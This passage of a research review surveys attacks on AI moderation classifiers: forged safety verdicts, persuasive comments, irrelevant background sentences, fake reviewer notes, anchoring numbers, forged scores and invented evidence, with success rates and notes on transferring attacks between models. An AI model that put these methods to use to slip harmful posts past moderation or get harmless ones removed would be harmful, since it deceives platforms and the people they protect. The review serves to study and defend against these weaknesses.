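### Forged verdicts

Forged verdicts did no better than commands against Jev on input moderation. Li and colleagues tried eight forgeries, including false approvals and fake results from an earlier safety check, and none got a flagged request through. Two made Jev more likely to flag requests. The same kinds of forgery got up to 9% of flagged requests past the general models.

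The result was different when the task was to decide whether an email was phishing, meaning a message designed to trick its reader. One forged verdict made Jev pass 19% of the emails it had flagged, another made it pass 24%, and the two together 29%. Jev had flagged only 62 emails, so the 95% interval for the last figure is wide, from 18% to 40%. The combined forgery also worked on general models, succeeding on 33% of the emails flagged by GPT-6 Astra and 28% of those flagged by GPT-5.6 Sol, but on only 8% to 11% of those flagged by the GLM models.

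A forged spam-check result or threat rating worked on 10% to 13% of the emails Jev flagged, while a forged claim that an administrator had approved the message worked on 3% to 5%. This may be because Jev treats a spam-check result as evidence about the email, whereas an administrator's approval has little to do with whether the email is fraudulent.

Li and colleagues attribute the contrast between the tasks to how each label is decided. A harmful request often matches a listed hazard, whereas judging phishing means weighing the sender, links, urgency and tone together. The explanation fits, but it rests on one phishing dataset. Jev was also worse at detecting phishing without an attack, catching 62% of phishing emails while the GLM models caught 77% to 81%, so more of its decisions may have been uncertain and therefore easier for the forgeries to change. If Li and colleagues are right, a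 rule against demeaning people, which depends on tone and context, would be easier to attack than a rule against naming a banned product.

A classifier trained specifically for safety can still be misled. A sentence presenting the email as a training example made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had caught before. With the same sentence, the general models missed between 0% and 28%, and Jev missed none. In a different task, detecting planted instructions, the sentence raised the share that Prompt Guard 2 flagged from 66% to 100%. A model trained to look for injections may treat any remark about the input as a warning sign.

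The addition with the largest effect on input moderation turned a harmful request into a question about why somebody might want such a thing. It got 56% of flagged requests past GPT-6 Astra, 54% past GPT-5.6 Sol and 9% past Jev. However, the addition probably changes the correct label. Li and colleagues acknowledge that accepting the softened request is not necessarily a mistake, because an answer that gives only reasons does little harm. Jev's low figure may partly reflect general strictness, since it also flagged 27% of the harmless requests, against 9% to 17% for the general models.

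Extra text can also get harmless material flagged. The GLM models flagged 9% to 12% of harmless requests, but 19% to 31% when the researchers added a sentence assuring the judge that the request was legitimate despite its alarming wording. An honest author who adds such a sentence to prevent a misunderstanding could therefore make a false flag more likely.

### Opinions and arguments

A bare opinion can be as effective as a command. In the September version of *JevAdvBench*, a note saying that an outside observer favoured a particular wrong answer, with no facts, command or claim of authority, changed 12.1% of Jev's decisions. The strongest fixed command changed 10.1%, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. An unrelated note changed 2.2%. The opinion also shifted another 35.6% of answers noticeably without changing the decision, which matters to a service that ranks posts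 by probability or sends uncertain ones to review.

The effect also depends heavily on the task. Wang and colleagues tried the same fixed opinion on three benchmarks. It flipped half of Jev's correct decisions about long mystery stories and 5.3% of its ratings of film reviews, but none of its answers to yes/no questions about a short passage. Somebody else's conclusion may seem more useful in a mystery, where the reader has to combine many clues, than in a short passage, which often contains a sentence that settles the question.

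Opinions are more effective when they come with reasons. In the October version, flawed reasoning flipped 77.2% of correct decisions, while opinions flipped 57.5%. The arguments rarely relied on commands. A filter for typical command phrases matched only 17 of the 536 arguments, and the rest still flipped 77.6% of decisions. A platform that blocked posts with such phrases would therefore miss nearly all of them.

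Some of the flawed arguments may have worked by introducing false claims about the case. Wang and colleagues ruled this out as far as they could by requiring comments that add no facts to the record. Their attack could attach up to ten short comments, each labelled as coming from an outsider. It flipped 75 of Jev's 216 correct decisions (34.7%). An independent model detected no violation of the limits in 65 of those 75, or 30.1% of the 216 decisions.

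A comment could offer a new reading of a fact in the record, add a step of reasoning, reinterpret the test that the question applies, or present a wrong answer as the better-supported one. For the pool post, a comment that reinterprets the test might say that "shutting people out" means only a permanent ban. Reinterpreting the test accounted for 62% of the successes that needed just one comment. On a subset of 59 questions, the full attack succeeded on 21. When the writing model got one generic instruction instead of the four approaches, the attack succeeded on only 5.

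As with the bare opinion, the attack worked best on long stories, where it flipped 65.7% of correct decisions, compared with 22.0% on yes/no questions and 19.0% on film reviews. When a question is vague, a comment can more easily change how the classifier interprets it.

Jev resisted better than the five other decision models in the study:

| Model | Flip rate | Jev's flip rate on the same questions |
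|---|---|---|
| Laya | 54% | 15% |
| Kev, 0.8 billion parameters | 62% | 31% |
| Kev, 4 billion parameters | 48% | 29% |
| Kev, 9 billion parameters | 47% | 28% |
| Strands | 67% | 30% |

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and models with more of them are usually more capable. Going from 0.8 billion to 4 billion parameters helped Kev, but going from 4 billion to 9 billion hardly did. Using a better model to write the comments helped the attacker more. When Wang and colleagues replaced the small model that wrote them with the stronger GPT-6 Luna, the share of decisions flipped by comments that passed the independent check rose from 34% to 58% on the subset. Attackers can expect better models each year, so 34.7% is unlikely to be the maximum.

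### Background details

A sentence can change a classifier's answer without arguing for anything. In one example from *JevOut*, Jev is asked to define a term in climate ethics and gives the correct option a probability of 0.97. Adding a sentence about consequences for later generations doesn't change the definition, but Jev then chooses a wrong option with a probability of 0.54.

Xu and colleagues tested four systems on 700 questions from seven datasets, covering knowledge, reasoning, law and the choice of software tools. For each question a system answered correctly, they chose in advance the wrong option it had rated most likely, and counted only switches to that option. Their rules barred added text that told the system what to choose.

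| System | Correct at first | One neutral sentence | One sentence aimed at the wrong option | Up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 508 | 2.2% | 16.9% | 61.4% |
| OpenSourceJev | 328 | 6.4% | 16.2% | 72.6% |
| Von | 328 | 7.6% | 21.6% | 73.2% |
| Plain Qwen | 285 | 8.4% | 18.6% | 64.9% |

The model that wrote the neutral sentences did not know which wrong option was the target. The low rates for these sentences show that extra text alone does not explain the effect. Plain Qwen, an ordinary language model that scores numbered options, is also affected, so the weakness is not limited to typed decision models.

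Additions of at most 32 words were enough to flip 40.9% of Jev's correct decisions. High confidence gave only partial protection, as the attack still flipped 45.5% of the decisions where Jev's confidence in the correct answer had been at least 0.9. Across datasets, the attack on Jev succeeded least often on legal reasoning (40.0%) and most often on choosing a software tool (85.7%).

The human annotators and the later audit by Wang and colleagues judged such additions very differently, so the figures in the last column are best read as upper estimates. The irrelevant background in *JevAdvBench* had a similar flip rate of 67.4% after a stricter review.

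An attacker can also prepare these additions on a different model. Among systems with different weights, an addition written for one moved another to the same wrong option in 21.1% to 31.2% of matched cases. Those rates include additions that had failed on the model they were written for. An author who cannot query a platform's classifier could therefore test sentences on a free model and have a fair chance of changing the platform's label.

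Keeping the classifier's probabilities secret would remove only part of the attacker's advantage. On Jev, writing up to 64 additions independently of one another reached 48.0%. The full method, which used the probabilities to decide which additions to develop further, added 13.4 percentage points. Li and colleagues found even less benefit from seeing the probabilities in their own small search on input moderation. It succeeded on 5 of 50 requests when the attacker saw Jev's probabilities and on 4 of 50 when the attacker saw only what the service did with the request.

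### False notes from reviewers

Some platforms let a model make a first judgment, ask a person for comments and then have the model decide again. Somebody could fake those comments. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, tested this on two datasets of hateful and harmless English posts. The model labelled a post, received its own label with a false note that a trained annotator had chosen the opposite one, and then labelled the post again.

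The simplest note contained only a statement of disagreement. Others included a reason specific to the post, a general rule for what counts as hateful, or both. The rule was limited to clear, direct and intentional attacks when the post was hateful, but also covered hate implied through stereotypes or coded mockery when the post was harmless. The table shows the share of posts that each model labelled correctly in one dataset, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, before and after a note with both a rule and a reason was added.

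| Model | Hateful posts, before and after | Harmless posts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.7% → 56.1% | 90.1% → 70.6% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 89.3% → 64.2% | 80.2% → 38.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.2% → 38.1% | 66.6% → 6.4% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 65.0% → 59.8% | 91.5% → 30.3% |
| Claude-4.5 | 82.5% → 34.1% | 88.7% → 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1% → 0.8% | 70.9% → 7.5% |

The false notes made models label hateful posts as harmless and harmless posts as hateful, and for several models the second effect was larger. Gemma4-E4B's accuracy barely changed on hateful posts, but it lost about two thirds of its correct answers on harmless ones. In the second dataset, where much of the hate is implicit, the first four models lost on average 69.7% of their accuracy on harmless posts and 23.1% on hateful ones. Llama-3.1-8B lost more accuracy on hateful posts than on harmless ones, and GPT-5.1 lost slightly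 more on hateful posts in the dataset shown above.

A note that expressed disagreement without giving a reason cut Claude-4.5's overall accuracy on the first dataset from 85.6% to 41.8%, while GPT-5.1's fell only from 83.9% to 80.5%. When GPT-5.1 received a neutral request to reconsider after a false note, its accuracy fell further.

These results are hard to apply to ordinary posts for two reasons. The notes for hateful and harmless posts used different rules, so the difference between the two columns may partly reflect which rule was more persuasive. The prompt also presented the notes' writer as a trained annotator, whose view a model has good reason to consider. When Lu and colleagues gave two of the models notes that supported the correct label, accuracy rose by 14.8 percentage points on average, compared with a fall of 26.5 points under false notes. A model that ignored all reviewers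 would therefore resist the attack but lose the accuracy gained from correct notes.

An author cannot normally write in the part of the prompt that holds a reviewer's judgment. That would change if a platform pasted authors' appeals, or other users' notes on reports, into that part. Someone could then use the report form to try to get a rival's harmless post removed, and most of these models would be easier to push towards removing a harmless post than towards clearing a hateful one.

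### Why the rates run from 2% to 92%

All the studies of Jev described here used version jev-1.13.0, so changes to the model cannot explain the spread in their results, but the studies differ in almost everything else.

| Study | Added text | Attempts per item | What counts as success | Rate on Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Lim | Planted command | 1 | Jev chooses the attacker's action | 1.8% |
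| Wu and Lim | Planted command, varied with stock phrases | 25 | The same, in at least 3 of 5 repeats | 3.5% |
| Hu and colleagues, September | Fixed opinion | 1 | Any changed decision | 12.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Two forged verdicts | 1 | A flagged phishing email passes | 29% |
| Wang and colleagues | Arguments without new facts | Up to 100 | An answer that is wrong by a clear margin | 34.7% |
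| Xu and colleagues | Background details | Up to 64 | A wrong option fixed in advance | 61.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, October | Command that redefines the task | Repeated batches of up to 24 | A wrong answer in at least 2 of 3 repeats | 92.0% |

When an attacker tries several texts on each question, the flip rate is the share of questions for which at least one text works, so it can be high even if most texts fail. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, independent of the others, one attempt would flip 5% of decisions and 24 attempts would flip 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Real repeated attempts raise the rate less than this, because some questions are much easier to flip than others. In the September version of *JevAdvBench*, a tenth of the questions accounted for 59% of the changed decisions.

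However, searching alone is not enough. With 25 attempts per case, Wu and Lim raised their success rate only from 1.8% to 3.5%. Their program rearranged stock phrases around the same instruction, whereas the attacks with the highest rates used a language model to write new text for each question. Tailoring the text to each case seems to matter at least as much as the number of attempts.

Some decisions are also much harder to overturn. In the tool-use cases, the attacker's action was often unrelated to the user's request, and Jev usually preferred a safe action by a wide margin. When the margin was wide and the command was inside a longer text that the attacker had not written, the search succeeded in 1 of 468 cases. Most successes came from close decisions or from cases where the attacker had written most of the tool's output. A post's author has the second of these advantages, having written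 nearly all of the text being classified.

Scoring rules explain some of the remaining difference. Wang and colleagues would have reported 44.9% instead of 34.7% if they had counted answers that only just crossed the threshold. How strictly researchers review the added texts also matters.

The rate most relevant to a platform depends on how much testing an author can do before posting. If the author adds one untested sentence, the closer match is the single attempts in these studies, where an opinion changed 12.1% of decisions and a background sentence aimed at a wrong option redirected 16.9%. The searches are a closer match for an author who can query the same model privately, although text that worked in private may fail under the platform's own prompt, which the author can't see.

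## How numbers in a post move a classifier

The flip rates for commands, arguments and background details do not separate the effect of numbers from the effect of the words around them. Several experiments isolate numbers, but most concern estimates, ratings and fact-checking rather than moderation. The numbers also play different roles in these experiments, and how much weight a number deserves depends on its role.

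### Four roles a number can play

| Role | How it might appear in the pool post | What a sound classifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant anchor | The author mentions living at number 87 | Return the same probability as without it |
| Claimed base rate | The author writes that only 3% of posts like this one break the rules | Use the platform's own records of how often they do |
| Statistic offered as evidence | The survey in which 87% of residents feel safer | Weigh its relevance, and how often violators cite such figures |
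| Forged score or popularity count | The author writes that the post scored 98 out of 100 for safety, or has 40,000 likes | Take scores and counts only from the platform's own data |

Anchoring occurs when a number shifts a later judgment to which it is irrelevant or only weakly relevant. Any such shift is an error.

A base rate is how common something is before anyone looks at the particular case, here the share of similar posts that break the rule. A true base rate does matter. If a classifier has assumed one rate and the actual rate is different, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

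corrected odds = classifier's odds × (odds at the actual rate / odds at the assumed rate)

Suppose the classifier uses a base rate of 50% for violations among such posts and gives this one a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the actual rate is 20%, the corrected odds are 4 × (1/4) / 1 = 1, a probability of 50%. A false base rate in a post could therefore make the classifier's estimate badly wrong if the classifier used it. The post's author usually has no access to the platform's records and has an obvious reason to name a low figure.

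A classifier should give a statistic in a post only as much weight as its likelihood ratio justifies, which for the 87% survey is hardly any. An author who forges a score makes it look like the result of an earlier judgment. The platform already has the real scores and counts, so a classifier does not need to rely on the ones an author types. Even 40,000 genuine likes would not make the pool post more acceptable, because it would still call for exclusion.

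### Irrelevant numbers and numerical estimates

In the best-known anchoring experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a number from a wheel of fortune and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% after the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% after it stopped at 65.

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, adapted this design for six small, older language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. Each prompt gave a random number, asked whether some percentage was higher or lower, and then asked for an estimate. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability p(i) that the model gave to each answer from 0% to 100% and took the weighted average:

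expected estimate = Σ i × p(i)

Changing the anchor from 10 to 65 raised the estimate by a median of 7.17 percentage points across the six models, compared with 20 points for people in the original experiment. The comparison is loose because the people answered one question and the models answered five different ones.

Valencia-Clavijo also tried to measure how much the number itself contributed. The prompt had four parts, including the anchor, and the models ran on all 16 combinations of them. The anchor's contribution to an answer, known as its Banzhaf value, was the average change in that answer's log-probability when the anchor was added to the other parts. In Gemma-2B, a higher anchor tended to raise both the estimate and the measured contribution, but in GPT-Neo-125M, estimates mostly rose while the contribution often fell. This mismatch may be partly because the measure averages over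 all 101 answers equally, including those to which the model assigns very low probability.

Larger models are less susceptible, but not immune. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 100 questions with two kinds of anchor. For 60 questions, the model first had to say whether the answer was above or below a given value, such as 2,500 for the number of fjords in Norway, and then give its own estimate. The researchers compared the estimates after high and low anchors:

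anchor index = |median after high anchor − median after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

An index of 0.5 means the estimates differed by half as much as the anchors did. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. For the other 40 questions, the researchers first gave a plainly irrelevant sentence, such as one about a slot machine stopping on 114, and measured how far the answers moved relative to answers without it. They counted a question as anchored if the shift was statistically significant and either the index was above 0.4 or the average relative change was above 20%.

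| Model | Anchored, after a comparison | Anchored, after an irrelevant sentence | Anchored, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The totals exclude questions with too few usable answers. A stray number in a post is more like the slot machine condition than the comparison condition, because a moderation prompt does not ask the classifier whether anything is above or below 87. The differences between models are large in the slot machine condition. Some of the effect may be noise, because the relative change averages absolute differences between separately sampled answers, which differ somewhat even without an anchor.

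### What reduces anchoring, and where it happens

Huang and colleagues tried six kinds of mitigation on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Asking the models to think carefully raised the share of anchored questions on both. Adding helpful background knowledge raised it from 34.7% to 50.5% on Llama and left it unchanged on Qwen. Asking the model to revise its answer also raised the share. Fine-tuning on unanchored conversations lowered it slightly, to 33.3% on Llama and 37.0% on Qwen. Changing how the models choose each word had mixed results.

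The largest improvement came from a reasoning step, in which the model set out a standard for its answer first. This cut the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 24.7% on Llama, but on Qwen the share went from 40.0% to 40.8%. All of the improvement was on questions with a comparison. On questions that followed an irrelevant sentence, the share rose from 29.0% to 33.3% on Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% on Qwen, so the prompt gave no clear protection against the kind of anchor most likely to turn up in a post. Models trained to reason did better, but they were also much larger than the two models in this test, and GPT-4o, which has no separate reasoning phase, was about as resistant to irrelevant sentences as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

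Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked for the anchoring effect inside models. They gave two Qwen and two Llama models 100 factual questions, each with nine numerical options, including the correct answer and both anchors. A sentence about a slot machine supplied the anchor, an irrelevant number. The control prompt replaced that number with a string of Xs of the same length, so the results show how much the number adds to the effect of the sentence around it.

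A high anchor raised the average answer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 20.2% of the range of options, and a low one reduced it by 14.1%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the shifts were only 2.3% and 6.3%. The researchers also measured the competition between two particular answers:

m = logit(correct answer) − logit(anchor answer)

A logit is the model's raw score for an option before it converts scores to probabilities, so m is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the high anchor lowered m by 7.1 on average, which multiplies the odds in favour of the anchor by about 1,200. The average answer moved much less than you might expect from such a large change in odds, because the model usually started with a very strong preference for one option.

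To find which parts of each model produce the anchor's effect, Owusu and colleagues ran the model on the control prompt but replaced most of its internal signals with those from the anchored prompt. If keeping a small set of control signals restores the original m, that set carries most of the effect. Their best method, which selected connections between components, recovered 92% to 97% of the difference, averaged over sets of different sizes. The simplest method of selecting whole components recovered 36% to 67%. The effect therefore depends more on particular connections than on a few biased components that an engineer could switch off.

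High and low anchors acted through nearly the same layers within each model. These were the middle and later layers in Qwen and the earlier layers in Llama, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' findings on anchoring in Llama-3.1-8B. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, changed which connections mattered most, so a repair developed for one model might fail on its next version. A platform that rents a model over the internet cannot make such repairs.

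### Jev and the dice

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 41,500 responses from Jev, includes the largest test of anchoring on a typed decision model. In that test, the researchers gave Jev a fixed shoplifting case and asked for a sentence between 3 and 9 months. A line before the case gave the sum of two dice, from 2 to 12, and the researchers collected 500 responses for each sum.

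Jev's average sentence was 6.338 months when the sum was 2 and 6.811 months when it was 12, a difference of 0.473 months, or about 8% of the scale. The average fell slightly between sums of 2 and 4 and generally rose from 5 onward. It differed by 0.302 months between sums of 3 and 9, compared with 2.53 months for the same two numbers in the experiment with legal professionals that inspired the test. By that comparison Jev was fairly resistant, though the two experiments used different cases and response formats.

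Jev's confidence in its sentences was also very low. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the average never exceeded 17.6%, and it was 0.8% after a sum of 12. Anchors may have less effect on clearer cases. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that strongly favoured an answer, even a wrong one, were less affected by anchors than less confident models were. If the same is true of moderation, an irrelevant number should matter most for borderline posts.

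A small shift can still change what a platform does. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that acts without human review when the probability of an option is at least 80%. If the probability falls from 83% to 77%, the system sends the request to a person, even though its preferred option is the same.

These results may not apply to moderation labels. In each experiment the answer was itself a number, so the anchor suggested a possible answer or at least a direction. A house number such as 87 is not on the same scale as "violation" and "no violation", and it is unclear which label it should favour. Anchoring is a more obvious risk when a platform asks the classifier to rate severity from 0 to 10 than when it asks for a yes or no.

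### Base rates that the classifier takes on trust

The study of Jev did not test base rates. Its five bias tests covered anchoring, framing, money already spent, the appeal of eliminating a risk completely, and conjunctions. The conjunction test, the closest to a test of base rates, checked whether Jev rates two things together as more likely than one of them alone, which breaks a basic rule of probability. Jev made this error in 54% of 15,000 responses to 30 scenarios. This is an indirect reason to doubt that Jev would combine a base rate with other evidence correctly.

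Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, measured how much language models rely on a stated rate. Six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI system, and the prompt stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study were AI-generated. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so an ideal judge would raise its log-odds that a text was AI-generated by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The models' log-odds shifted by less than that before post-training (the training that turns a raw model into an assistant), but for most of them the shift was larger than 2.77 afterwards.

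Overreaction of this kind would make a false base rate more damaging. Suppose the post with odds of 4 to 1 includes a claimed base rate of 20%, where the classifier had assumed 50%. A classifier that believed the claim and used it correctly would arrive at a probability of 50%. If it moved its log-odds one and a half times as far as it should, it would divide the odds by 8 instead of 4 and arrive at 33%. However, Laubrock presented the rate as a fact about the study, in the experimenter's part of the prompt. A model might trust the same figure less if it appeared in the text being classified, which the experiment did not test.

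A platform can estimate the real rate without asking authors. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested a method that needs no labelled examples. It first assumes that the rate equals the average of the model's own probabilities on earlier texts. It then corrects the probabilities for new texts, averages them to get a new estimate of the rate, and repeats these two steps until the estimate settles.

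The researchers changed the mix of labels in five datasets and measured Jev's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The method reduced the error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on the hate-speech dataset HateXplain, but made no reliable difference on the other three. The HateXplain reduction is small, since Jev's error there was 27.9 points before any change in the mix. Recalibrating with labelled texts helped much more. But even a rough estimate from the platform's own posts is better than a rate chosen by someone who wants a particular label.

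### Forged scores

Numbers that look like ratings can have a much larger effect than dice. In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) asked six models that read text and images to rate the visual appeal of 700 street photographs from 0 to 10. Each photograph appeared with a printed line telling the model to rate it 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The printed number explained between 18% and 77% of the variation in ratings, depending on the model. Its effect was 2.5 times that of severely degrading the image. When asked for an immediate rating, Qwen3-VL-8B copied the number whenever it was 2, 4, 6 or 8. Asking for step-by-step analysis first did not remove the effect.

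Because the printed line was an instruction, this result mixes anchoring with instruction injection. Shalankin therefore tried other wordings on three of the models. Presenting the number as the image's score had the strongest effect, and attributing it to another person generally had the weakest. When the number was presented as a score of 8, Qwen3-VL-4B copied it every time. On Gemma-4-E4B, the most resistant model, a low rating of 2 reduced the average by 0.57 points when presented as a score and by 0.28 when attributed to another person, while the bare number had no significant effect. Making a number look like the answer to the question seems to matter more than just including it.

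*MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) found smaller shifts in decision models that accept images. When the input included an incorrect judgment, the probability of the wrong answer it named rose by an average of 7.49 points in cases where the final decision stayed the same. In the general models underlying those decision models, it rose by 14.29 points. Correct judgments raised the probability of the right answer by 4.81 and 8.57 points respectively, so a judgment in the input shifts the models toward its answer whether or not it is correct. An operator who pastes in a genuine earlier score would want this effect, but it is a weakness if the author can write something that resembles the score.

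Neither study tested likes, shares or follower counts. The forged spam-check results got 10% to 13% of flagged phishing emails past Jev. That test is closer to a moderation task, but the forgeries were verdicts in emails, not popularity counts in posts.

### Altered numbers and verdicts on truth

Some moderation rules cover false or misleading claims, and for these the number may be the main thing to check. Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, tested how well language models check numbers when given the relevant evidence. They took claims from fact-checking sites, each with a document that confirmed or contradicted it, and changed the numbers in the claims. For example, a true claim that revenue was 5 million dollars became false when they changed the figure to 50 million.

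The table gives results for models that received instructions but no examples. The first column of figures gives the share of original true claims that each model called true. The other columns give the share of altered claims that it called false, as the benchmark required.

| Model | Original | Raised by 10%, in words | Scaled and rounded | Random digits | Minus sign added | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
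| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 69% | 88% | 91% | 63% | 11% |
| Qwen3 32B | 84% | 59% | 78% | 85% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 73% | 89% | 91% | 47% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 57% | 68% | 79% | 25% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 86% | 94% | 89% | 33% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 84% | 95% | 97% | 55% | 26% |

Scaling multiplied the number by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and random replacement swapped it for another with the same number of digits. The models usually detected these changes. Most models missed more of the 10% increases, but those numbers were also spelled out in words, which may have made the changes harder to detect. Small exaggerations of real figures may therefore be harder to catch than wildly invented figures. The models often treated the minus sign in negative percentages as a typing error, but only 51 claims had negative percentages.

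Masking, which in this benchmark meant replacing each digit with a # sign, had by far the largest effect. No model called more than 26% of the masked claims false. The models tended to fill in the missing number from the evidence and confirm the claim. Aarnes and Setty label masked claims false because the evidence does not match them as written. That label is debatable, since a claim with a missing number is neither true nor false, and the models had no third option. When masking is used as a defence, a model may still restore the number if it can find it elsewhere in its input.

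Showing the models one example of each kind of altered claim helped Qwen3 32B much more than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of masked claims called false rose from 16% to 68% for Qwen, but only from 26% to 29% for Gemini. The examples also made Qwen stricter about harmless changes. When a correct range, such as "between 20 and 30 percent", replaced the exact figure in true claims, Qwen accepted 62% of them without the examples and 44% with them.

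Models that miss an altered number when the evidence contains the correct one would presumably do worse without evidence. Moderation classifiers usually have no evidence to check a post against.

### Invented evidence

*NumPert* paired altered claims with genuine evidence, whereas *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired false claims with invented evidence that supported them. A language model used news articles to write 4,800 false claims at three levels of subtlety, along with supporting material such as made-up expert statements and reports of leaks. It then revised that material to remove conflicts with well-known facts. The tested models rated how far they believed each claim, from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

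| Model | No evidence | First draft of evidence | Revised evidence | Revised evidence with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 | 2.81 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 | 2.99 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 | 2.71 |

These are averages for the subtlest claims. Crude evidence hardly changed them and even made GPT-5 more sceptical, but the revised evidence moved every model in the table from disbelief to the believing side of the scale. Wan and colleagues report an average rise of 93%, though that percentage depends partly on the scale starting at 1. GPT-5's rise of 1.97 points is still large, at about half of the scale's four-point range. A single piece of revised evidence also produced a substantial rise.

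Reasoning made the models easier to mislead. After reading the revised evidence, Qwen-turbo rated the subtlest claims at 4.05 with its reasoning phase and 3.36 without it, although the two versions had started at nearly the same level. Wan and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model draws conclusions from the material it receives instead of checking whether that material is sound. This may be consistent with the finding that reasoning partly protects against anchors. Reasoning about a pelican's weight gives a model other things to consider besides a slot machine, but reasoning about a survey may only produce more reasons why the survey matters. An operator who turns on reasoning to deal with stray numbers could therefore make the classifier more vulnerable to invented statistics.

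In the study's mitigation, a second model reads the evidence and, without checking the facts, describes what it seems designed to make the reader believe. This description goes before the evidence as a warning. When GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings (last column of the table), belief fell for every model but stayed higher than it was without evidence. GPT-4.1 had also written the false evidence, which may have helped it recognise the intent. When other models wrote the warnings for GPT-5, its average belief fell less, to 3.37 with warnings from GPT-5 itself and 3.51 with warnings from Qwen2.5-72B.

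The test used only fabricated evidence, so it could not measure a false alarm rate. Most honest authors who cite a survey also want to persuade somebody, so a warning about persuasive intent might lower a classifier's trust in their surveys just as much. A platform would need to know whether it does before using the method.

### From ratings and verdicts to moderation labels

These experiments show that numbers can shift estimates and ratings, that models often miss altered figures when checking facts, and that invented evidence can make false claims more believable. It is only an inference that an author can keep a forbidden post up by adding a statistic, and the strength of that inference depends on the rule.

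The inference is strongest for rules against false or misleading claims. If a classifier has to decide whether a post about a medicine is misleading, an invented trial result that makes the claim seem true leads directly to the wrong label. The link is less direct for the pool post, because a classifier could treat the council survey as accurate and still recognise a call for exclusion. To change the label, the number would have to distract the classifier from the rule or make the exclusion seem like a reasonable policy. The high flip rates in studies of background details and flawed arguments make this plausible, but those studies did not measure the separate effect of numbers.

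No published experiment appears to have added invented statistics to posts and measured how a model given a moderation prompt labels them. One of the closest studies is *Beyond Belief* (2026), which asked language models to judge the credibility of machine-written items. Annotators audited 150 of these items and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, eight misleading and none verifiably false. All eight misleading items contained a fabricated statistic that one of the study's prompts had introduced. Eight items are too few to measure an effect, and judging credibility is different from judging whether a post breaks a platform's rule.

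Researchers could test directly whether the number itself changes the labels. Using posts with settled labels, they could compare each classifier's answers to three versions: the original post, the post with an invented figure ("87% of residents feel safer"), and the post with the same claim but no figure ("most residents feel safer"). If the last two versions flipped equally many labels, the claim about residents would be causing the changes, and removing the number would leave most of the problem in place.

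## Masking the numbers an author supplies

To keep the numbers an author supplies from influencing the label, an operator can mask them, replacing each with a neutral placeholder before the classifier processes the post. For example, "87% of residents feel safer without them" becomes "PERCENTAGE of residents feel safer without them". The masked text still shows that the author cited a survey, but not the figure.

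### A suggestion without a test

No published paper appears to propose or test masking author-supplied numbers as a defence for prompted classifiers. The suggestion is based on the anchoring experiments and on masking that researchers do for other purposes. In the experiment by Imperatrice and colleagues, dice shifted Jev's sentences. They recommend testing whether irrelevant details change a model's answers, rather than hiding those details.

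The closest experiment tested language models that grade text. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt included metadata that described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text. Adding the metadata lowered Claude-4.5-Sonnet's average rating by 0.71 points and the share of texts it passed by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average rating fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points, while Llama-3.1-8B's ratings hardly changed. In a separate test on a company's classification data, similar metadata changed 10% of correct judgments to a wrong label.

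Kapetanovic and colleagues consider leaving prior scores out of the prompt the direct way to avoid the problem. They did not test this as a defence, but their baseline prompt had no metadata, so the differences above also show what removing the whole metadata block would undo. Masking only the score might achieve much less. On selected tasks, adding the block changed the models' probabilities markedly, while changing the score inside it made comparatively little further difference. This pattern was clearest for GPT-4.1. The researchers tried only scores below the pass mark.

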